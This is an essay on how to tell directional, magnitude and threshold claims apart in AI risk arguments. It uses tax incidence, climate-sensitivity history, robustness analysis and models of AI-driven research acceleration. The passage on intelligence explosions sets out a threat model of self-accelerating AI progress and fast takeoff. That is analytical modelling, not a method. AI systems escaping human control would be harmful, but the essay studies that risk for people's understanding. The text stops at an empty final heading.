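# Robust directional predictions and calibrated models in AI risk arguments

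## Claims about direction, size and thresholds

Arguments about AI risk hold that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do enormous harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Both supporters and critics of these arguments rely on models, meaning accounts of what affects what, sometimes in equations and more often in prose. Some conclusions of these models give only a direction, such as that AI progress will speed up or that competition will make companies less careful. Others give a year, a speed or a probability. The two kinds of conclusion need quite different evidence, and they are easy to confuse.

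### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) asked in *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* whether anyone had published a refereed paper arguing that the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, is fairly high. He wanted the paper to include "a formal model or calibration of some sort". He had asked many well-informed people and received no concrete answer. He reasoned that if the chance of catastrophe were 99 percent, or even 30 percent, somebody ought to be able to model the basic mechanics. He asked readers what they would infer from the absence of such papers, though he granted that it did not make the claims of high risk wrong.

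Cowen repeated the complaint in May 2023 on EconTalk, economist Russ Roberts's podcast. He said anyone can find many models of COVID or climate change, decide whether they like them, and see how they do against data. But after some 20 years of serious discussion of AGI and existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or its whole future), he said, "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out." The excerpts appear in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post that drew several replies. According to the episode description reprinted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he also thought people worried about AI were too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

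One reply was that models did exist. A commenter under the forum post cited a 2022 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps leading to catastrophe. Ten months before Cowen's blog post, the *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) had also mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements in software that accepts probability estimates. In August 2023 members of that project published *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in which readers set their own probabilities with sliders.

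These works meet perhaps half of Cowen's request. They state their assumptions so that critics can examine them. But their numerical inputs are opinions, and the MTAIR members conceded that two experts may answer the same question with 15 percent and 80 percent. There is also no series of past AI catastrophes to test the results against. Another commenter had built a small simulation in which alignment (how well an AI's aims fit its makers' intentions) improves at first, then collapses once AI systems can deceive better than humans can supervise. According to the commenter, Cowen looked at it and agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence.

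Other people thought the request itself was mistaken. One of them wrote under the same post that we know so little about the technical paths AI will take, or about the preferences an AGI would have, that any mathematics at this stage would be "pretense of knowledge". *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* applies the objection to government. It argues that a state must justify restricting people because of a speculative risk, and examines whether the published probabilities provide that justification. *Where's the foom?* also took up Cowen's question ("foom" is slang for a sudden runaway rise in AI ability). In the discussion under it, one participant said that the physicists who feared an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere at least knew what it meant to calculate that, whereas there is no comparable science of intelligence. The poster replied that Los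 Alamos had no complete science of socioeconomics either, and that a model of some core step would be enough to bring to a discussion. That is a fair answer, though a model of one step is a much lower standard than a model of how the world ends.

The phrase about pretense comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). Hayek valued algebra because it lets economists describe how the parts of a market are related without knowing the actual figures. He called the results pattern predictions, and he criticized colleagues who went on to supply numbers they could not know. Cowen's "formal model or calibration" treats the two as one, but the charge of false precision applies to calibration and hardly at all to a formal model whose author leaves the numbers open. Hayek acknowledged that such a theory has "somewhat limited content", and he used the point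 to defend an account of unemployment that most economists of the day disregarded and that statistics could not confirm.

### A sales tax

Suppose a good sells for $60 and the government puts a $6 tax on each unit. At the old price sellers would keep only $54, so they offer less, and the shortage pushes the price up. The higher price drives off some buyers. The market settles where the amount buyers want matches the amount sellers offer, with buyers paying more than $60 and sellers keeping less. This follows from only two facts: when the price rises, buyers want less and sellers offer more. The prediction that buyers will pay more is a directional claim, a claim about which way something moves, and it holds for any ordinary supply and demand curves.

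How much more they will pay is a magnitude claim, and for that one needs elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that a one percent change in another brings about. If demand has an elasticity of 0.5, a one percent rise in price cuts purchases by half a percent. For a small tax,

buyers' share of the tax = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

Purchases fall by the percentage rise in the buyers' price times the demand elasticity. Output falls by the percentage drop in what sellers keep times the supply elasticity. Purchases and output have to fall equally, so the side that responds less to price must take the larger price change. With a supply elasticity of 1 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, buyers bear 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67 percent, and pay $64. If the demand elasticity is 2 instead, they bear 1 ÷ 3, or 33 percent, and pay $62.

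The claim that a higher tax brings in more money is a threshold claim, one whose direction reverses when a parameter passes a certain value. A tax of zero raises nothing. If some tax is so high that nobody buys, it raises nothing either, so revenue must peak somewhere in between. Where it peaks again depends on the elasticities. The table assumes straight-line supply and demand curves and a supply elasticity of 1, with both elasticities measured at the untaxed price.

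| | Demand elasticity 0.5 | Demand elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price to buyers after a $6 tax | $64 | $62 |
| Buyers' share of the tax | 67% | 33% |
| Tax that raises the most revenue | $90 | $45 |
| Weekly revenue at a $60 tax | $2,400 | $1,200 |
| Weekly revenue at an $80 tax | $2,667 | $533 |

Raising the tax from $60 to $80 increases revenue in the first market and cuts it by more than half in the second, though the same theory applies to both. Someone who knows that revenue peaks at some tax level, but not which side of the peak the market is on, can't predict whether a tax increase will raise or lower revenue.

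AI risk arguments mix claims about direction, size and thresholds. "More computing power makes AI systems more capable" is a claim about direction. "AI will match the best human researchers before 2028" is a claim about size because it gives a date. "AI that does AI research will set off ever faster progress" is a threshold claim, though it sounds like a directional one. It holds only if each improvement helps the next one enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

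### Parameters, structure and two meanings of "calibrated"

The elasticities in the tax example are parameters, numbers that set the strength of an effect. The example also makes structural assumptions about what affects what, and in what form, such as that buyers respond to price and that many sellers compete. A conclusion is robust if it stays true when the parameters or the model itself change within a stated range. The rise in the buyers' price is robust across all positive elasticities, but the 67 percent figure is robust to few changes.

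Changing a model's structure can affect its predictions more than changing its parameters. If a single seller with a constant cost per unit replaces the competing sellers, and customers have a demand elasticity of 2 at every price, the seller earns most by charging twice its unit cost, including the tax in that cost. A $6 tax therefore raises the price by $12. Buyers bear 200 percent of the tax, whereas the competitive formula can't give a figure above 100 percent for any pair of elasticities. The new model still predicts that the tax raises the price, but the formula for the size of the increase no longer holds. Under a legal cap on the price including tax, the predicted direction would be wrong too, since buyers would pay the same as before and find less for sale. Formal robustness tests cover only the changes that modelers thought to try.

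People in this debate use "calibrated" in two senses, which causes confusion. An economist calibrates a model by setting its parameters, from data or judgment, so that it yields quantities, and this is what Cowen wanted. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, and the MTAIR members meant this sense when they called people's estimates "poorly calibrated". A model can be calibrated in the economist's sense and have no track record. Nobody can build a track record on a catastrophe that can happen at most once, so one can only score forecasters on other questions and hope that their skill carries over.

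In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, said that economists' standard tools suit marginal changes and risks that markets can price. He said economists are less comfortable with unlikely events of enormous scale, especially when the probabilities are themselves uncertain.

### Carbon dioxide and warming

In climate science, which Cowen himself uses as a comparison, researchers predicted that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet long before they had a good estimate of how much. *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2024), part of the American Institute of Physics's history of the field, begins in the 1850s. Eunice Foote, an American amateur scientist, put a tube of carbon dioxide in the sun, measured how it heated, and speculated that an atmosphere with more of the gas would have made the planet warmer. John Tyndall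 identified several heat-trapping gases in the laboratory in 1859. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C. E.O. Hulburt's estimate in 1931 was about 4°C, and Guy Stewart Callendar's in 1938 was 2°C.

They were trying to estimate what is now called equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that remains once the climate has settled after a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate science, put the best estimate at 3°C in its 2021 *Summary for Policymakers*, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Its previous assessment gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C and no best estimate. Somerville (2025), in *The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC*, still treated the 3°C figure as current. After scientists worked out the direction of the effect, it took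 well over a century to narrow the likely range until its top was less than twice its bottom.

The history supports directional reasoning less than people sometimes suggest, because for about half a century most experts rejected the direction too. In 1900 Knut Ångström published laboratory measurements that seemed to show that a trace of carbon dioxide already absorbs all the heat it can, so adding more would do almost nothing. His objection challenged the structure of the argument, which is the right way to challenge a directional claim, and it was hard to answer with the physics of the time. It failed because it treated the atmosphere as a single slab. Heat escapes to space from thin upper layers, and more gas there changes the balance even if the air below is saturated. AIP judges that the scientists who dismissed Callendar "were reasoning well enough", given how poorly radiation and climate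 were understood then.

By 1979 the physics was much better, and a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney looked for neglected physical effects that could reduce the warming to a negligible amount. The panel wrote in its report, published by the National Academies, that it had tried but "been unable to find" any. This claim is stronger than a prediction of direction alone, since an effect can have the predicted sign and still be too small to matter, but it is far less specific than a precise estimate.

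Several sound directional predictions can also apply at once, and the effects they describe can oppose each other. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, while aerosols (fine particles in the air) cool it on balance. The IPCC finds that this cooling has offset part of the warming. Someone who knew only the directions of these two effects could not have predicted whether the planet would warm.

### Two opposite errors

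Estimates of the warming from carbon dioxide ranged from 2 to 6°C in 1938, and it would have been a mistake to conclude from that threefold spread that carbon dioxide has no effect. People make the same mistake about AI when they dismiss an argument because its numbers are weak. The shortage of refereed models and the disagreement among experts are good reasons to distrust any particular probability of catastrophe, but they don't show whether the argument has the direction right. A critic who disputes the direction has to find a faulty step in the argument, as Ångström tried to.

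It is a mistake to infer a date or a probability from a correct prediction of direction alone. Arrhenius was right that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, but he could not work out from the physics of absorption how much coal people would burn. He first thought carbon dioxide might take three thousand years to double at the rate industry was then burning fuel. By 1908, with coal use climbing, he spoke of warming within a few centuries. The American Institute of Physics now says doubling could come as early as the late 21st century.

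A more recent statement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Sixteen Nobel laureates signed it. Cowen also signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The statement says that AI "may" become radically more powerful over the next ten years and that this "could" drive the transformation. Fortune (2026) quoted one of the organizers, the economist Anton Korinek, as saying "We are driving in the fog". Citing the statement as a forecast for 2036 therefore overstates its claim.

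Cowen also makes directional claims. Asked in 2026 what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, he answered "Not much", and said the exact speed would depend on economic and political circumstances. He has asked for something more definite from people who worry about AI risk. Yglesias (2026) wrote in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that Cowen had been challenging them to make predictions on which one could invest. Yglesias replied that the investment advice he had received from such people was mostly bullish, and that the tips that paid off were of the "buy Nvidia" sort, after the leading maker of AI chips. He did not expect this to satisfy Cowen. An investor who believed AI would keep improving had reason enough to buy a chip maker's shares, but could not work out when to sell them just from believing that AI could one day cause a catastrophe.

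## How to test whether a conclusion depends on its numbers

An investor who trusts the direction an argument predicts, but not its dates, wants to know which of its conclusions would change if a number turned out to be wrong. Economists, statisticians and biologists have each developed ways to test this. Some methods require only a rough idea of what affects what, while others require a full model with a range for every input.

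### Direction without a formula

In economics, comparative statics means comparing the best choice, or the point where a market settles, before and after something changes. The textbook method is to pick a formula and solve it, which leaves it unclear whether the answer came from the economics or from the formula. Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, removed much of that doubt by deriving the exact condition under which the best choice moves in a single direction as a parameter rises.

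Take a person deciding how much of some activity, x, to do. Each unit costs 1, and t measures how well the activity pays. Here are two possible payoffs:

Payoff A = t√x − x

Payoff B = t·ln(1 + x) − x

At the best x, a little more would add as much benefit as cost. For A this means t ÷ (2√x) = 1, so x = t²/4. For B it means t ÷ (1 + x) = 1, so x = t − 1.

| t | Best x under A | Best x under B |
|---|---|---|
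| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 16 | 7 |

The formulas give the same value at t = 2, so a modeler who calibrated on that one observation could not choose between them. By t = 8 one forecast is more than twice the other, but x increases with t in both formulas.

We can see why without calculus by comparing the best x at a low t with any smaller amount. At the low t, the larger amount is at least as good as the smaller one. Raising t increases the gain from moving up to the larger amount, so it remains at least as good. The argument works for jagged curves, for increasing returns, and for things that come only in whole units. Milgrom and Shannon's condition is weaker still. It requires only that once t is high enough to make the larger amount worthwhile, it stays worthwhile as t rises further. If that condition fails, then for some pair of options, a rise in t makes the smaller one the better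 choice.

*Comparing Optima* (Milgrom 1994) shows that in models that weigh a benefit against a cost, many simplifying assumptions about the benefit do not affect directional conclusions. For example, if a conclusion about the direction of a risk-averse investor's choice holds for every straight-line pattern of expected returns, it also holds for every curved one. A critic may be right that real returns are not linear, but this does not change the model's directional conclusions. *Comparing Equilibria* (Milgrom and Roberts 1994) gives similar results for the points where markets settle, and adds a formal way to tell which assumptions are critical to a conclusion. *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke 2025) shows that much weaker conditions are enough when one compares only two cases, such as a monopolist and a social planner.

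The usual mistake here is to check whether t makes x more productive instead of whether t raises the return on one more unit of x. Suppose x is the number of lamps, t is their brightness, and the payoff is 20 − 8/(tx) − x. A higher t improves the payoff at every x, yet the best x is √(8/t), which falls from 2 to 1 as t goes from 2 to 8, because brighter lamps reduce the need for another lamp. Anyone who argues that companies will do more safety research once AI makes that research more productive has to rule out this effect.

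A directional prediction can also fail when a person makes several choices at once. If a new tool raises the return on an hour spent on either of two tasks, but raises it far more for one, a worker with a fixed day will spend fewer hours on the other.

### Bounds from weak assumptions

Even good data often cannot settle a policy question, because nobody observes what would have happened under the policy people did not choose. The economist Charles Manski has spent much of his career on this problem. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) describes his approach, partial identification, for philosophers. The analyst works out and reports the whole range of answers that fit the data and the assumptions.

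In a hypothetical group of a hundred chemical plants, sixty join an inspection scheme. Twelve of the sixty later have an accident, as do sixteen of the forty that stayed out. The raw rates are 20 percent and 40 percent, but the difference of 20 percentage points may not be the effect of inspections. If all hundred plants had joined, anywhere from none to all of the forty that stayed out might have had an accident, which puts the overall rate between 12 and 52 percent. The same reasoning gives 16 to 76 percent if no plant had joined. The table shows how the range narrows as we add assumptions about which plants chose to join.

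| Assumption | Accident rate if all join | Accident rate if none join | Change due to the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12–52% | 16–76% | −64 to +36 points |
| Joiners were at least as accident-prone as the rest | 12–20% | 40–76% | −64 to −20 points |
| Joiners were at most as accident-prone as the rest | 20–52% | 16–40% | −20 to +36 points |
| Joiners were just like the rest | 20% | 40% | −20 points |

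With a yes-or-no outcome and no assumptions, the range of possible changes is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero. The scheme reduced the accident rate by at least 20 points if the managers who signed up were worried ones running dangerous plants, but it might have done nothing or even caused harm if they were careful ones. An argument over the 20-point figure therefore becomes an argument over who joined, which can be investigated.

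The last row of the table gives a precise answer because its assumption is very strong. Under what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, the more an analyst assumes, the less reason anyone has to believe the result. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact policy conclusions that rest on assumptions nobody has reason to believe. In an award acceptance speech, Manski (2026) said that this practice leads governments to maximize a hypothetical welfare instead of the actual one, and to see little value in further research or in strategies for coping with uncertainty. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* examines the defense that researchers respond to incentives to give a single number, and concludes that the practice has appeal in limited contexts at most.

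Bounds can be too wide to help, as in the first row, and a weak assumption can still be false. The data don't favor the midpoint of the first row, a 14-point fall, over any other value in the range, so quoting it as the estimate would be misleading. A hundred plants are also a small sample for learning about plants in general, and the table doesn't account for sampling error.

### Break-even values

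For a threshold claim, the quickest test is to find the parameter value at which the conclusion flips and then see which side of it the evidence is on. Consider again the good that sold for $60, and the proposal to raise its tax from $60 to $80. With straight-line supply and demand,

tax that raises the most revenue = $30 × (1 ÷ demand elasticity + 1 ÷ supply elasticity).

Revenue falls equally on both sides of this peak, so taxes of $60 and $80 bring in the same amount when the peak is at $70. If the supply elasticity is 1, the peak is at $70 when the demand elasticity is 0.75. Raising the tax from $60 to $80 increases revenue if the demand elasticity is below 0.75 and reduces it if the elasticity is higher.

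The finance ministry doesn't need to know the demand elasticity exactly. If estimates from good studies range from 0.2 to 0.5, it can ignore the disagreement. If they range from 0.5 to 1.5, it can't predict even the direction of the effect, and averaging the estimates would only hide that uncertainty.

But the break-even value changes with the other parameters. It drops to about 0.55 with a supply elasticity of 2 and rises to 3 with a supply elasticity of 0.5. Below a supply elasticity of about 0.43, there is no break-even value, and the increase pays off however buyers respond. An analyst who reports a single break-even value has fixed every other parameter, perhaps without noticing. It is better to report the combinations of values at which the conclusion reverses. Those combinations still depend on the shape of the curves and on competition among sellers, and a search over elasticities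 can't test either one.

### Which input drives the spread

When a model yields a number with a wide range, sensitivity analysis identifies which input is responsible. Some researchers use "sensitivity analysis" to mean checking whether a conclusion holds as parameters vary, while others use it for the broader study of how inputs affect outputs, including which inputs matter most (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen 2023, *Robustness analysis*).

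A town that wants to estimate its yearly loss from floods might multiply three inputs:

- the yearly chance of a flood, between 0.1 and 10 percent
- the number of houses at risk, between 8,000 and 12,000
- the loss per house, between $50,000 and $100,000

The answer lies between $400,000 and $120 million a year, a 300-fold range. The chance of a flood contributes a factor of 100, the loss per house a factor of 2 and the number of houses a factor of 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each input has a definite share of the spread. If the inputs vary independently, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a log scale, the chance of a flood accounts for 97 percent of the variance, so it would be a waste to pay for a better count of houses.

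A wide spread in the estimate need not matter to the decision. A levee that prevents all these losses for $300,000 a year is worth building at every combination of inputs. If it costs $5 million a year, the break-even chance of a flood is between 0.42 and 1.25 percent, depending on the other two inputs, and the town's range for that chance runs from far below those figures to far above them. The town needs a better estimate before it acts only in the second case.

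The ranking of inputs is reliable only if the ranges are. If an overconfident engineer had put the chance of a flood between 1 and 2 percent, that chance would have seemed no more important than the loss per house. Changing one input at a time can also miss inputs that matter only in combination. If the base case has neither fuel nor a spark, adding either one alone produces no fire, and an analyst might conclude that neither matters.

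### Agreement across models

All these calculations start from a model, and the model may be wrong. The population biologist Richard Levins wrote in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that a faithful model of interacting species might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. He thought modelers could not maximize generality, realism and precision at once, and he was willing to give up precision. He assumed only that a curve rises or falls, or bends one way, so his predictions were inequalities, for instance between tropical and temperate species.

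Even such loose models contain artificial assumptions, so Levins analyzed the same problem with several models that shared core biological assumptions but made different simplifications. He called a result that appeared in all of them a robust theorem, and summed up the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, three of his models predicted that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. One model had two separate habitats, another had a continuous range of environments, and the third added simple genetics.

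Levins also gave an example of a result that fails the test. A standard equation for population growth is dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where r is the rate of increase and K is the number the environment can support. Theorists had derived a purely directional result from it, that a high r leads to a smaller average population. Levins noted that adding a plausible term, −px, for animals lost to outside predators can reverse this result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, increasing r from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the population from 500 to 800.

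Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, turned Levins's idea into a procedure, using a model of predators and prey. In its simplest form,

change in prey: dV/dt = rV − aVP

change in predators: dP/dt = abVP − mP

where V is the number of prey and P the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate r, predators die at rate m, a sets how often predators catch prey, and b sets how many new predators each catch supports. The populations cycle forever around averages of r/a predators and m/(ab) prey. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the prey become more numerous and the predators fewer. A farmer who sprays a pest that has natural enemies may end up with more of the pest.

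Weisberg then added to the model a limit on how many prey the land can support, and after that a limit on how much each predator can eat. In the table's example, the pesticide cuts r from 1 to 0.8 and raises m from 0.5 to 0.7, with a = 0.01 and b = 0.1.

| Model | Average prey, before and after | Average predators, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest form | 500 → 700 | 100 → 80 |
| With a limit of 2,000 prey | 500 → 700 | 75 → 52 |
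| With that limit, and at most 10 prey eaten per predator per unit of time | 693 → 1,204 | 91 → 55 |

The directions are the same in every row, but the sizes differ. The endless regular cycles disappear as soon as the model includes a limit on the land, so they resulted from leaving that limit out.

After finding the common result, the modeler in Weisberg's procedure looks for the structure that produces it in each model. In the predator-prey models, the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. The modeler then states a conditional: other things equal, if a system has this structure, a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators. Next, the modeler interprets the mathematics in terms of real animals and searches for conditions that break the link. To apply the conditional to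 a particular field, someone still has to show that the structure exists there and that nothing overrides it, a step that people who cite a robust result often skip.

### The objection that models share assumptions

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, thought that agreement among several false models is evidence for very little. As Weisberg reconstructs their argument, if at least one of the models is true, then whatever they all imply is true, but if all of them are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement establishes nothing. It may reflect, in words that Houkes and colleagues quote, "something common among the frameworks and not something about the world".

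Houkes and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, in which neighborhoods separate sharply even if people want only a third of their neighbors to be like themselves. Suppose some result of the model holds however far the residents can see across the board. This would be evidence about a real city only if one of the versions tried were the right model of that city. If residents move mainly because of rents, none of the versions is right, and trying more distances won't help.

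Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that they had misread the logic. His argument concerns models that share a core C but use different simplifications V₁, V₂ and so on. If C implies the result when combined with each V, and the V's cover every admissible alternative, then C alone implies it. If the list is incomplete, one gains confidence in proportion to how wide it is. The modeler uses observations to choose C and later to test its predictions. On this account, agreement between models shows what follows from C, but showing that C is true takes other evidence. I think Levins was right about the logic, though his slogan overstates what agreement between models shows.

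The philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova renewed the criticism of robustness analysis in 2011. *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni 2012) sets out their objections and replies to them. One objection is that some false assumptions always remain. For example, a model of forest succession gave the same result without the assumption that a new tree instantly replaces each dead one, but its other false assumptions went untested. The other objection is that the models are rarely independent, since modelers use the same techniques and may pick assumptions because they produce the result. *Robustness Redux* (Odenbaugh 2013) adds a dilemma. The replacement for a false assumption is either true, in which case the modeler could have used it from the start, or also false.

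Kuorikoski and colleagues replied that every model has some false assumptions, and that a model can still represent gravity if its gravitational constant is slightly wrong. They asked for a modest kind of independence: no prior reason to expect two false assumptions to push the result the same way. In economic geography, industries cluster when economies of scale are large, firms have market power and transport is cheap. This result holds whether transport costs rise linearly with distance or a fraction of the goods "melts" on the way like an iceberg. Both assumptions are false, but in different ways, so the clustering probably does not come from either one. They also expected rival researchers to have good reason to look for fragile results.

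However, they conceded that robustness analysis helps only if the core assumptions are reasonably realistic, and that no amount of it will help if a whole field never questions those assumptions. This matters for AI risk because, for example, several theorems about power-seeking assume an agent that maximizes expected utility.

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, attacked the intuition that agreement among models would be a remarkable coincidence if their shared conclusion were false. If several bathroom scales from different makers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person weighs 300 pounds, because the weight causes the readings. Harris argues that no such causal process links the world to the conclusions of a set of models. McLoone, Orzack and Sober (2025) argue that a derivation, once proved, is a logical truth and so can't change an ideal reasoner's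 probabilities. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, replies that real modelers are not ideal reasoners, and that they learn something when an assumption they thought necessary turns out to be dispensable. But Lehtinen agrees that this alone is not empirical confirmation.

The modest version is enough to separate conclusions that depend on numbers from those that depend on structure. If the direction stays the same under straight-line and iceberg costs, it doesn't come from the exact form of transport costs. When models agree, it is therefore most useful to list the assumptions they share, since the conclusion could still fail if one of those is wrong. Disagreement can be even more useful. Houkes and colleagues describe one group whose argument-based model failed to reproduce Kevin Zollman's results about communication among scientists, which allowed the group to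 identify the assumptions responsible for the difference.

### Are pattern predictions too weak to test?

Hayek compared making his pattern predictions to watching a ball game. A spectator who knows the rules can tell which kinds of moves to expect, but could predict the score only by knowing the state of every player's attention, muscles and lungs at each moment. Hayek called pattern predictions second best, but insisted that observation could refute them.

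Critics can fairly reply that a prediction of direction is easy to get right, so its success is weak evidence. If a rival theory makes a rise and a fall equally likely, one correct prediction of a rise doubles the odds in favor of the theory that made it. If the rival treats every part of the range as equally likely, a correct prediction that picks out one hundredth of the range multiplies the odds by 100. It takes seven independent correct predictions of direction to exceed that. When everyone already expects the rise, as with the prediction that AI systems will become more capable, a correct prediction barely changes the odds.

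The phrase "other things equal" makes a claim even harder to refute, because a defender can blame any failure on something else. Levins distinguished several uses of the same theoretical result. A scientist can apply it to a particular case, claim that it holds if nothing else interferes, or claim only that a process pushes in a certain direction, whatever the outcome. The last claim is the safest and the hardest to refute by watching outcomes.

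Theorists can make directional predictions riskier by predicting several directions at once and by naming in advance what would count as interference. The predator-prey model implies that killing both species at a higher rate will increase the prey and reduce the predators, and that killing them at a lower rate will do the reverse. Vito Volterra developed the model to explain why predatory fish had become more common in the Adriatic during the First World War, when fishing had declined. A fall in predator numbers would have counted against it. People who make claims about what raises the chance of a human catastrophe can't wait for the outcome, so they have to find intermediate steps that leave a record.

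### A checklist

1. Write the conclusion down as a claim about direction, size or a threshold, and state the conditions under which it should hold.
2. List what affects what. Check whether the direction follows without a particular formula, and look for effects that push the other way.
3. Drop the assumptions with the least support and work out the range of answers that remains.
4. Find the combinations of parameter values at which the conclusion flips, and see whether the evidence lies clearly on one side.
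5. If the conclusion is a number, find the input that causes most of its spread, and check that the range for each input is honest.
6. Rebuild the argument with a different structure. List the assumptions that every version shares, and try to find a version without them.
7. Name an observation that would count against the conclusion before going to look for it.

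## When AI that does AI research speeds up its own progress

The argument that AI could set off ever faster progress in AI goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

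The conclusion needs a further premise about the size of each improvement. Suppose the first such machine scores 100 on some scale and designs one that scores 110, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The scores run 110, 115, 117.5 and so on. Every machine designs a better successor, as Good expected, yet none reaches 120. If each improvement is instead 1.5 times the one before, the scores pass 1,000 after ten steps.

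The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) treats the question as one about returns on reinvestment and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies away when k is below one and grows when k is above one. Fermi's team ran the reactor at a k of 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth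 of a second. Yudkowsky did not claim that minds behave like uranium, and he pointed out that Fermi understood neutrons far better than anyone understands how hard it is to improve a mind.

### Research effort and harder ideas

Current models of this process replace Good's single machine with a workforce. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at research amount to a larger research staff, which then produces better AI systems. A company can use improved software in its research almost at once, whereas new chips depend on years of construction. Researchers therefore focus mostly on a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with computing hardware and human staff held fixed. It would cause a fast takeoff, a short period in which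 AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it.

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level of the technology, for example how much useful work AI software gets out of a given chip, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- R is research effort, which one can think of as a number of researchers.
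- λ, between 0 and 1, reflects the loss from duplicated work. Doubling R multiplies the speed by 2^λ, so at λ = 0.5 twice as many researchers make progress 1.41 times as fast.
- β, above 0, measures how much harder ideas become to find as the technology advances.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall scale.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

With a fixed research staff, the growth rate falls as A rises. Keeping it steady requires a growing staff, and Chan and colleagues note that this has happened in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development.

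For every λ above zero, the equation supports the directional claim that more research effort means faster progress at any given level of technology. So if AI adds to research effort, progress is faster than it would otherwise have been at that level. Progress may not keep getting faster, though, because each advance also makes the next one harder.

### The break-even point

Suppose AI takes over all the research and runs on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips do the work of more researchers, so R rises along with A. If R grows as A^η, then η is the percentage by which research effort rises when A rises by one percent. Putting this into the growth rate gives

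growth rate ∝ A^(λη) · A^(−β) = A^(λη − β) = (A^β)^(r − 1), with r = λη/β.

The number r is the returns to research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that A^β grows in proportion to the total research done so far, adjusted for duplication. When this total doubles, AI adds to it 2^r times as fast. If r is above one, the speed more than doubles, so the next doubling takes less time than the last.

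Each doubling of A^β multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^(r−1). The table uses made-up values of r and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Growth rate after each doubling | Time for ten doublings | Length of the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | × 0.87 | 20.2 years | 4 years |
| 1 | × 1 | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1.2 | × 1.15 | 5.8 years | 3 months |

Lasting acceleration therefore depends on passing a threshold, so Good's "unquestionably" does not follow. In the first row, AI does all the research and every system is better than the one before, but growth still slows.

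But software can still improve a great deal when r is below one. Suppose AI multiplies research effort by 100 on the day it takes over the research, with λ = 0.5 and r = 0.8. The growth rate jumps tenfold and then starts to fall. By the time it returns to its earlier level, A^β has grown 100,000-fold, unless software reaches a physical limit first. Progress that is not self-sustaining could therefore still be too fast for society to keep up with. If r is only slightly above one, a noticeable speedup could take a great many doublings.

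### Adding up the loops

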